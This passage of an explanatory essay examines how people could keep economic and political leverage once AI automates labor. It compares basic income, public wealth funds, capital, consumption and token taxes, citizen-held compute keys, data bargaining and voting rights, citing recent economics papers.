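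This answer is convincing for the jogger, but it makes freedom depend on how easily the powerful can act together. A few executives who control the leading AI systems could agree on a plan in one meeting, and thousands of copies of the same system might coordinate even more easily. Ordinary people also need to know that others will join them before they can resist a government, and a government that uses AI to read their messages could stop them from finding out whether others would.

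## What could replace the leverage that labor gave?

A strike can work even where the law forbids it, because its power comes from people stopping work. Any replacement would have to rest on a law, a contract or a technical system that someone else maintains. So it matters how much each proposal would let people spend, what it would let them withhold or decide, and who could take any of this away.

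| Proposal | What people could spend | What they could withhold or decide | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular payment | Very little | Any government that can pass a budget |
| Public wealth fund | Dividends or public services | Only what they decide through elections | A government that changes the fund's rules |
| Individual shares | Dividends | Shareholder votes, if the shares carry them | A government that stops protecting the shares, or the owners themselves by selling |
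| Personal compute rights | Rent from leasing computing power | The computing power | Whoever controls the locks on the chips |
| Data bargaining | License fees | New data | Developers who find other data |
| The vote | Whatever voters can win | Who governs and what they tax | Whoever controls the armed forces |

### Basic income

A **universal basic income** is a regular payment to everyone, without conditions. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report that experiments have generally found that it improves well-being and security and has little effect on how much people work. In a German experiment they cite, about 100 people received €1,200 a month for three years and worked about as much as a comparison group. No country has made such a program permanent.

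The people in these experiments knew when the money would stop, and most of their neighbors still had jobs. So we can't tell from the experiments whether a government would keep paying once most voters lived on the payments.

A basic income also adds less to a worker's bargaining power than it might seem. In the Nash bargain, it cancels out because she receives the same amount with or without the job. It helps her mainly by letting her hold out longer, which raises her bargaining weight, but a higher weight gains her little once a machine can do her job almost as cheaply.

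In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that payments to people without capital become charity once those people have no leverage, even if the money comes from the government. He expects massive redistribution if voters stay in control, but he worries that they won't.

A government could also weaken a basic income without abolishing it. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed payment soon becomes irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, so the law would have to tie it to output or capital income. Capital owners would then have a reason to lobby for slower increases. If output grew by 15 percent a year and the payment by 5 percent, the payment's share of output would fall by five sixths in 20 years. Recipients would still get a raise every year, which might make it hard to organize a protest.

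### Giving people capital

**Universal basic capital** would give everyone shares instead of cash. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, see this as insurance. The shares would probably pay much more if AI transforms the economy, just as wages and tax revenue fall. If AI stalls, they would pay little, but people would still have their wages. The payments also grow with the capital stock, so politicians don't have to raise them every year.

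Mark Garman proposed in 2025 that large companies give part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. He suggested basing their contributions on domestic sales to discourage companies from moving abroad. Actual government measures are far more modest. A US law of July 2025 gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 in it. At 7 percent a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

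Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, since inequality would otherwise return. Russia's experience supports this argument. In 1992, the government gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply within months, which helped a few buyers gain control of valuable businesses.

Saving more before AI arrives may not give people more leverage. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which people control AI labor in proportion to their wealth. Everyone saves to get ahead, and the one-year interest rate reaches about 10 or 16 percent under two sets of forecasts for AI's arrival, compared with 3 percent if wealth brings no such control. But everyone in the model starts with the same wealth and responds in the same way, so nobody's share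 of control changes. In reality, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and could hardly save enough to compete. A public grant of company shares would change who owns what, and the shares would be cheaper to buy before investors expect AI to make them valuable.

The public's share of capital can also shrink over time. Suppose that capital earns 20 percent a year, and that a public fund pays out 5 percentage points of this while private owners spend 2. If the fund starts with a tenth of all capital, it has about a twentieth after 30 years. Its payments are 66 times as large by then, so people are much richer, but they have lost about half their voting power as shareholders.

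### The record of public funds

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part-time. The dividend is also very popular. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services.

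But the state constitution protects only the fund's principal, and Alaskans have no enforceable claim to a dividend of a particular size. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state supreme court upheld the cut. Walker's successor won office in 2018 after promising much larger dividends, but legislators never went back to the old formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the fund held more than $80 billion.

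Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or roughly $350,000 per Norwegian. It pays no dividends to individuals. Since 2001, a rule has limited the government's average annual spending from the fund to the expected return, now set at 3 percent. Parliament could abandon this rule, but governments of the left and right have largely kept to it. Norway's success may therefore depend more on its politics than on the fund's design.

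The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, but it has less influence than its size suggests. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, which passed with more than three quarters of the votes.

In 1976, Swedish unions backed a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner to give workers control of companies. Profitable companies would have had to issue new shares each year, worth 20 percent of their profits, to funds run by workers' representatives. In time, these funds could have owned a majority of many large companies. Business owners fought the plan, parliament created a much weaker version in 1984, and a new government abolished it in 1992. The funds in Alaska and Norway have never put owners' control of domestic companies at risk. One failure doesn't prove much, but owners may resist losing control more than they resist sharing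 dividends.

### The case for taxing capital

A government needs revenue to pay a basic income or buy shares for its citizens. Trammell and Patel argue that, after full automation, a progressive tax on capital will also be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit.

Until now, they say, accumulating capital has tended to correct itself by making workers scarcer and capital less profitable. Once robots can do all the work, this correction stops, and a family's income depends on how much it owns, how much of its income it reinvests and what return it gets. Rich families tend to save more and have access to better investments. Private companies, which most people can't invest in directly, hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

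Suppose one family is ten times as rich as another. The richer family earns 8 percent a year on its wealth and reinvests everything, while the poorer family earns 6 percent and spends half of that. After 50 years, the first family is more than 100 times as rich as the second. If their spending habits stayed the same, a flat annual tax of 2 percent on wealth would leave the gap growing about as fast. To stop the gap from growing, the tax rate would have to rise with wealth.

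Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved at the same rate and got the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If some people keep saving more or earning higher returns, the coefficient would move toward 1.

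New companies now shift some wealth away from old fortunes, because founders and early employees get a share of the growth. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when AI systems replace human entrepreneurs and belong to people who already own capital. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machinery with underused labor.

They want governments to redistribute capital itself, so that power is widely shared as well as income. They write that if the aim were only to share income, the state might as well own everything. They also favor high taxes on large inheritances and grants for people who inherit little. About half of bequests is money people had saved in case they lived longer, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Mowshowitz doubts the tax would raise much, because he expects medicine in a world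 with transformative AI to keep the very rich alive.

Because capital moves so easily between countries, all of these taxes would need international cooperation, and governments would have to agree on them before one country had attracted most of the world's capital.

### Who would pay a capital tax?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a capital tax could fall on workers even if every country adopted it. (Thomas Piketty argued in a 2013 book that inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments tax wealth.) Savers couldn't avoid a global tax by moving their money abroad, but they could still spend more and invest less. They would do so if the tax pushed their return below what they want for postponing consumption, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Capital would then become scarcer until firms paid enough to cover both the tax and the return savers want,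 which would leave less for wages.

In the running example, an extra three cents of capital cost per $1 unit of output is enough to undo the doubling of the wage. A tax of that size would therefore wipe out workers' whole gain if investors refused to accept a lower return.

But the tax has also raised 3 cents. If the government gives all of it to workers, they are worse off only because the economy now has less capital and produces less. So in this case the tax takes nothing from owners in the long run. It replaces part of workers' wages with a government payment, which makes workers more dependent on the state.

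Albrecht's argument is strongest while wages are still large enough to absorb the tax. In the running example, a tax that raised 20 percent of output couldn't come out of wages alone, because wages are only 6 percent of output. If labor's share fell to zero, owners would bear the tax, and the economy would grow more slowly because they would have less to reinvest.

Albrecht doubts that labor's share will get that low. For that to happen, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people at everything, or the return on capital must stay high however much capital there is. AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year because newer models make it obsolete. If savers also want a 3 percent return, new capital would have to earn more than 33 percent a year, forever. Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before the end state that Trammell and Patel describe.

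Savers also respond less strongly in practice than in his simple model. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch estimated that German workers bore about half the cost of increases in local business taxes. Firms can move to the next town more easily than to another country, so workers might bear less of a national tax.

### Two stages of taxation

Korinek and Lockwood avoid part of this problem by separating two kinds of income from capital. The **normal return** is the minimum investors need to make an investment worth its risk. Anything above that is a **rent**. Suppose investors would build a data center for a return of 8 percent a year, but it earns 20 percent because no rival can get a permit. The government could tax away nearly all of the extra 12 points and they would still build it, but taxing the first 8 points would deter some investors.

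A tax on pure rents gives owners no reason to invest less, so they can't pass it on to workers. But rents are hard to recognize. An investor who backs ten companies and expects nine to fail needs an enormous return from the tenth. A tax collector who looks only at the tenth might think that return is a rent, when it is the investor's reward for taking risks. Korinek and Lockwood still expect rent taxes to become more valuable, since a few AI companies may dominate their markets.

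In their first stage, labor matters less but people still do most of the consuming. Taxes on wages then stop raising enough money. The most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is:

maximum revenue = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is labor's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and labor's share falls from 60 percent to 6 percent, the maximum drops from 46 percent of output to under 6 percent. All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of GDP.

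Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes instead. A 100 percent tax on purchases would halve what any fortune can buy, whether its owner spends it now or in 20 years, so saving wouldn't change the tax burden. People who are already rich would pay the tax on wealth they had accumulated earlier, and the government could share the revenue equally. But at very high rates, people would evade the tax, buy on the black market or make more things at home.

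In the second stage, AI systems or a few owners who already have all they want reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax then reaches little of the economy, and governments have to tax capital directly, including its normal return. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now means less growth later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of AI capital a year. With different assumptions about how people value future consumption, it is about 11 percent.

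Even a 4 percent tax would make people rich if AI capital grew fast enough. If that capital could grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, it would still grow by about 15 percent with the tax, and so would people's income. The model can be used to calculate how much to collect, but it assumes that a human government can tax an AI entity that owns all the capital in the economy, and it doesn't include a reason for the entity to pay.

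### Robots, computing power and tokens

In the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood favor taxing the AI that households use, such as a robot cleaner or chatbot, because this is a tax on consumption. They would mostly keep taxes on the robots and chips that firms use in production for the second stage, because these taxes discourage investment. Korinek and Stiglitz think a robot tax could also encourage inventors to develop technology that makes workers more valuable. The tax would have to come early, because it stops working once labor is worth very little.

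*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar a customer pays for tokens. Business use would be exempt. The customer's country would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue.

AI companies could evade a token tax by underreporting how many tokens they sell. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose that cloud providers be required to check the count from outside, that an average rate be applied if that fails, and that the system itself be inspected as a last resort. They have no solution yet for people who run models on their own machines. They want governments to pass the tax soon, before they depend on AI revenue and lose their incentive to look after citizens.

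### What land can pay for

Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets to the list. Energy is also easy to tax because companies already meter it.

But the tax can't exceed what the land earns, or nobody would want to own it. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of world income, so Trammell and Patel think a tax on them would raise far too little to stop inequality from growing. It could still support a good living standard. In the running example, 5 percent of output would be $100,000 per worker, well above the old wage of $60,000. In practice, a government would collect less, partly because it is hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation system. If growth eventually made land much scarcer, a tax on it could raise far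 more.

### Which policies still work after full automation?

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in three scenarios. If AI remains a tool that people use, inequality rises temporarily, then returns toward its earlier level because human thought is still scarce. If AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others, the same happens, though the rise may last longer. If AI can do every essential task, labor's share of income goes to zero. The share that goes to AI software also shrinks, because software is easy to copy. The computers and robots that run it become the scarce input, and their owners receive nearly all income.

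| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Capital or compute tax that funds a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Compute and robot permits that fund a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Land, energy or consumption tax that funds a basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Token tax that funds a basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged |

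In *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, the state auctions a limited number of permits to build robots and computing capacity, and pays out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would have to pay before they built, which makes evasion harder. Because the state could refuse to sell more permits, the policy would give governments some leverage over AI companies, but individuals would gain none of their own.

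The token tax does poorly in the model by Growiec and colleagues because they treat it as a tax on income from software. Irwin and colleagues propose taxing the customer's whole bill, which must also cover the cost of the hardware, so cheap software alone would not eliminate the revenue. Growiec and colleagues also leave out market power. If a few companies can keep their prices high, software may continue to earn a large share of income.

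### Computing power that people could withhold

Taxes and dividends give people money but little to bargain with. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) warn that a government can later withhold wealth it has distributed. They suggest states could also give each person a unique digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. People could then withhold computing power as workers can now withhold labor.

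The leverage this gave would depend on how much computing power the keys controlled. In the running example, a walkout by 1 percent of workers cuts output by 0.6 percent before AI and by 0.06 percent after. Suppose that computing power earns half of all income and that citizens' keys control 40 percent of it. If 1 percent of citizens switched off their share, output would fall by about 0.2 percent. That is less than the loss from a walkout before AI, but more than three times the loss from one after.

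The keys would have to cover new chips as well. If the law applied only to existing chips, and the country's computing power doubled every year, the citizens' 40 percent would shrink to about 1 percent in five years. Someone who leased out her share for a year couldn't withhold it until the lease ended, and if the rent were her only income, she might not be able to afford to withhold it even then. If people could sell their keys outright, many might do so, as Russians sold their vouchers.

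The same three authors describe technology that might make such keys possible, though they propose it to stop smugglers. A chip could require regular authorization to keep running, much as an owner can disable a stolen phone. They don't expect these locks to be perfectly secure. Whoever issues the authorizations might also be able to bypass the citizens' keys, so the plan would work only if no single company or agency controlled the system. No country has tried it. Governments could build it more easily while they still need voters and before most of the chips are in place.

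### Bargaining over data

People also supply the information that AI systems learn from. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users should bargain over it together. One person can't get much alone, because information costs almost nothing to copy and competition pushes its price toward zero. A large organization representing them could negotiate over payment, what AI companies may use the data for, and what those companies have to report.

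Such groups may break antitrust law if competitors use them to set prices together. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to create exemptions. They also want producers to publish in ways that stop AI companies from taking the data without negotiating.

News publishers have already tried something similar with search engines and social media. Australia passed a law in 2021 that pushed Google and Facebook to pay for news, and both signed deals worth many millions of dollars. When Canada followed in 2023, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news on its platforms there. Publishers could make Google pay because it wanted to keep showing news, while Meta decided it could do without it.

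AI companies will have the same choice. If a company can produce an adequate substitute for a guild's data, the guild can't charge more than the substitute would cost. The guild also can't withdraw data the company has already copied. It has the most leverage over information that is new and hard to get elsewhere, such as local reporting or recent medical results. Even then, a few members could ruin the bargain by selling on their own, and AI systems may eventually gather much of this information themselves. Data bargaining could therefore help people most in the next few years, while AI companies still depend on the data people produce.

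### Votes, law and organization

Nearly all of these arrangements depend on a government that keeps enforcing them, so the vote matters more than any of them. Mowshowitz doubts that people could defend the vote through the ability to cause disruption that Trammell and Patel count on. He sides with Jan Kulveit, who expects people to lose their useful capacity for violence along with the value of their labor, and then to lose control of the state. If Kulveit is right, people can't count on winning their rights back later.

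Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would put off giving AI systems any rights, partly because their copies could soon outvote people. They also suggest training AI systems to follow values chosen by a citizens' assembly. This would give ordinary people some say over what the systems will and won't do, as long as developers followed the assembly's decisions.

The law can also give people power that doesn't depend on being the best at a job. Jurors can refuse to convict even if a machine would judge the evidence better. But this power is vulnerable to arguments about efficiency. In December 2025, the British government proposed removing juries from many less serious criminal cases in England and Wales to help clear a court backlog.

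Workers still have most of their leverage today, and unions could use it to win lasting rights as well as raises. But rights that depend on employment can disappear with the jobs. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees in the country, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with between 500 and 2,000, they elect a third. A company that automates until it has fewer than 500 employees generally doesn't have to give workers any seats, however large its profits. Seats that belonged to citizens or local residents would survive the loss of the jobs, but unions would have to persuade today's workers to strike for them.
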